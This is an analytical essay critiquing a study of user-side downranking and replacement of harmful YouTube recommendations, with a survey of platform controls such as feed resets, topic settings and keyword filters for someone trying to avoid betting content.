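Software on the user's device can change a feed without the platform's help. Li and colleagues tested two ways of doing this with 18,000 automated browsers. Each browser first watched about 100 videos, of which none, a quarter or half were harmful. It then chose one video in each of 30 rounds of recommendations, from either YouTube's homepage or its list of videos to watch next. The browsers favoured videos near the top of the list regardless of content. The three kinds of history, two lists and three treatments made 18 conditions, with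 1,000 browsers in each.

In the downranking condition, the software sorted the whole list from least to most likely to be harmful. In the replacement condition, it swapped each video it classed as harmful for a random harmless one. The remaining browsers got YouTube's list unchanged. To test whether these changes would retrain YouTube, the researchers measured the share of harmful videos in its list before the software altered it.

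| Harmful share of viewing history | No intervention | Replacement | Downranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +2.5 | +2.3 | +0.8 |
| 25% | +0.6 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| 50% | −1.7 | −2.2 | −3.1 |

The figures are percentage-point changes on the homepage over the 30 rounds. Downranking did significantly better than no intervention for every kind of history, but replacement didn't for any of them. Harmful videos made up an average of 7.0% of the final homepages with downranking and 8.5% with no intervention. In the list of videos to watch next, neither method made a significant difference.

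Li and colleagues suggest that replacement did worse because random videos disrupted YouTube's profile of the user. A simpler explanation is that replacement changed fewer videos. It acted only on those above a threshold, 7% to 10% of the homepage, so it would have changed only two or three of the 30 videos a browser watched. Downranking reordered the whole list in every round, and it also moved down somewhat suspect videos below the threshold, which replacement left in place.

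Replacement may still be better for the user, because it removes every video the software classes as harmful, while downranking leaves them at the bottom of the page. The study's measure of "exposure" doesn't reflect this difference, because it is based on the list before either method changes it.

### Why clean histories got worse and harmful ones got better

Without any intervention, the harmful share rose by 2.5 points for browsers with clean histories and fell by 1.7 points for those with half-harmful histories. The browsers chose videos by position alone and did not try to avoid harmful ones, though Li and colleagues take the rise as a sign that moderation may fail even users who actively avoid harmful content.

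Both groups were probably moving toward what YouTube shows someone with no particular taste. The harmful share of the homepage averaged 7.3% over all rounds for clean histories and 10.2% for half-harmful ones. If the shares changed at a steady rate, the gap between the groups shrank from about 5 points to less than 1. This fits Hosseinmardi and colleagues' finding that YouTube's recommendations largely stop reflecting an old interest after about 30 videos. Because the harmful share fell without a tool, a fall alone doesn't show that a tool works.

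Classifier errors are another possible explanation. The classifier read only titles and descriptions, and in its own test it wrongly flagged 22 of 280 harmless videos, or 7.9%. If it had the same error rate on real homepages, the corrected harmful share would be only 0.7% for the untreated figure of 8.5%, and negative for the downranked figure of 7.0%. The false-positive rate must therefore have been lower on real homepages, but it could still have been high enough to account for most of the flagged videos.

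The same classifier both chose which videos to move down and measured the result. Suppose it tended to flag harmless videos with alarming titles, such as true-crime documentaries. Downranking would make the browsers watch fewer of these, YouTube would recommend fewer, and the measured harm would fall even if truly harmful videos were just as common. A drop of about 1.5 points in the false-positive rate would explain the whole difference between downranking and no intervention. People could check this by labelling a random sample of the final homepages without knowing which treatment each had received.

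The results for individual kinds of harm are inconclusive. Neither method differed significantly from no intervention for physical harm, sexual harm, or hate and harassment. But the figures in the paper's table of categories are shares of the flagged videos and add up to 100%. If downranking reduced all three kinds by the same proportion, these shares wouldn't change, and the comparison wouldn't show the reduction.

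For the same reason, these figures don't support the paper's conclusion that the overall improvement came mainly from less physical harm. For untreated browsers with clean histories, physical harm fell from 69% to 54% of flagged videos on the homepage. But flagged videos rose from roughly 5% to 7.5% of the homepage, so physical harm increased from about 3.5% to 4% of all recommendations there. Sexual content rose from about 0.6% to 1.8%.

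### Resets, topic settings and keyword filters

Platforms have added new controls since most of these tests. *Instagram feed filled with junk?* (Morris, 2024) reported that in November 2024 Instagram was testing a reset that would let people start over in Explore, Reels and the main feed. TikTok also lets users refresh their feed. A reset can remove what the system has inferred, but it doesn't change how the system learns. In the TikTok experiment, 44.5% of the first 200 videos shown to a new account that showed an interest in betting were about betting, so a reset might help Marta for only a few days if she kept watching.

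Topic settings are more specific. TikTok's *More ways to discover new content and creators you love* (2025) announced a "Manage Topics" setting for more than ten popular subjects, including sports, travel and nature. TikTok says the setting won't remove any topic entirely. Turning down sports might reduce betting tips, but it would also show Marta less of the football she enjoys.

Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) describes a page that lists the interests the system has inferred and lets users type in any subject they want to see more or less of. The page launched for Reels in December 2025 and reached the whole app in June 2026. A reporter who added snowboarding was surprised by how quickly the recommendations changed, according to Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*. For an unwanted preference, though,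 it matters more whether a request for less betting still holds after someone watches a betting video.

TikTok's keyword filters hide videos that contain words the user has chosen, and since June 2025 they have also used AI to catch similar words. The filters could hide betting videos from Marta, but only those that mention betting. They are less useful for self-harm content, whose creators often use code words, or for videos where the harm is in the images. Users also have to think of the words and type them in, which could distress someone trying to avoid the subject.

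YouTube has the most drastic option. People who delete their watch history and turn it off no longer get homepage recommendations, according to YouTube's *Manage your recommendations & search results*. They can also turn history off temporarily, so that what they watch during that time doesn't influence later recommendations. A newer experimental feature builds a separate feed from a written request, such as one for short guided meditations. But users can still reach the normal homepage with one tap, and the request expires after 30 days without use, according to YouTube.

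The announcements from TikTok and Instagram include no test results. Fairplay's *Teen Accounts Broken Promises* (2025), the independent test of Instagram's safety tools for teenagers, predates the new topic page. According to the BBC, it found that many tools failed and that nine others reduced harm but had limitations.

### Whether someone with an unwanted preference would use them

Many people don't know the controls exist. In a survey of 300 American adults by Liu and colleagues, 44% hadn't heard of YouTube's "Not interested" button, and only 35% knew about "Don't recommend channel". Among those who knew about "Not interested" and had received unwanted recommendations, 83% had used it, so better placement could help. Mozilla's volunteers gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos with a one-click button and 37 times without it. That difference was significant only after the researchers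 excluded the people who gave the most feedback, and excluding them could itself bias the comparison.

Companies may not want everyone to use these tools. Social Media Today suggests that Meta is counting on most people not changing their topics, since recommendations increase the time they spend in its apps. Teenagers may also stop reacting to harmful material. Time reports that 56% of teenage Instagram users said they hadn't reported harmful content or unwanted messages because they were used to it.

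Marta's main problem is timing, because "Not Interested" requires her to reject a betting video at the moment she most wants to watch it. If she presses the button ten times on Monday and watches betting videos again on Friday, the app may treat Friday's viewing as a change of mind. This would be sensible for cooking, where people's tastes change and nobody wants a permanent ban because of one bad week. For betting, she needs a choice that outlasts the impulse. Some casinos let gamblers ban themselves for a fixed period, and an app could similarly ignore new signs of interest in betting until a date she chose. Downranking software might also help because she would only have to install it once, although she could switch it off just as easily.

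Tools that depend on the user's initiative tend to work best for people who already recognise the problem and have the energy to deal with it. Someone with an eating disorder may not see dieting videos as a problem, or may believe that they help, and someone in acute distress may be unable to work through a settings menu. Parents or clinicians could help some of these users, but a parent often can't see what an app is showing a child. An adult drawn to videos of children has no reason to use any of these tools.
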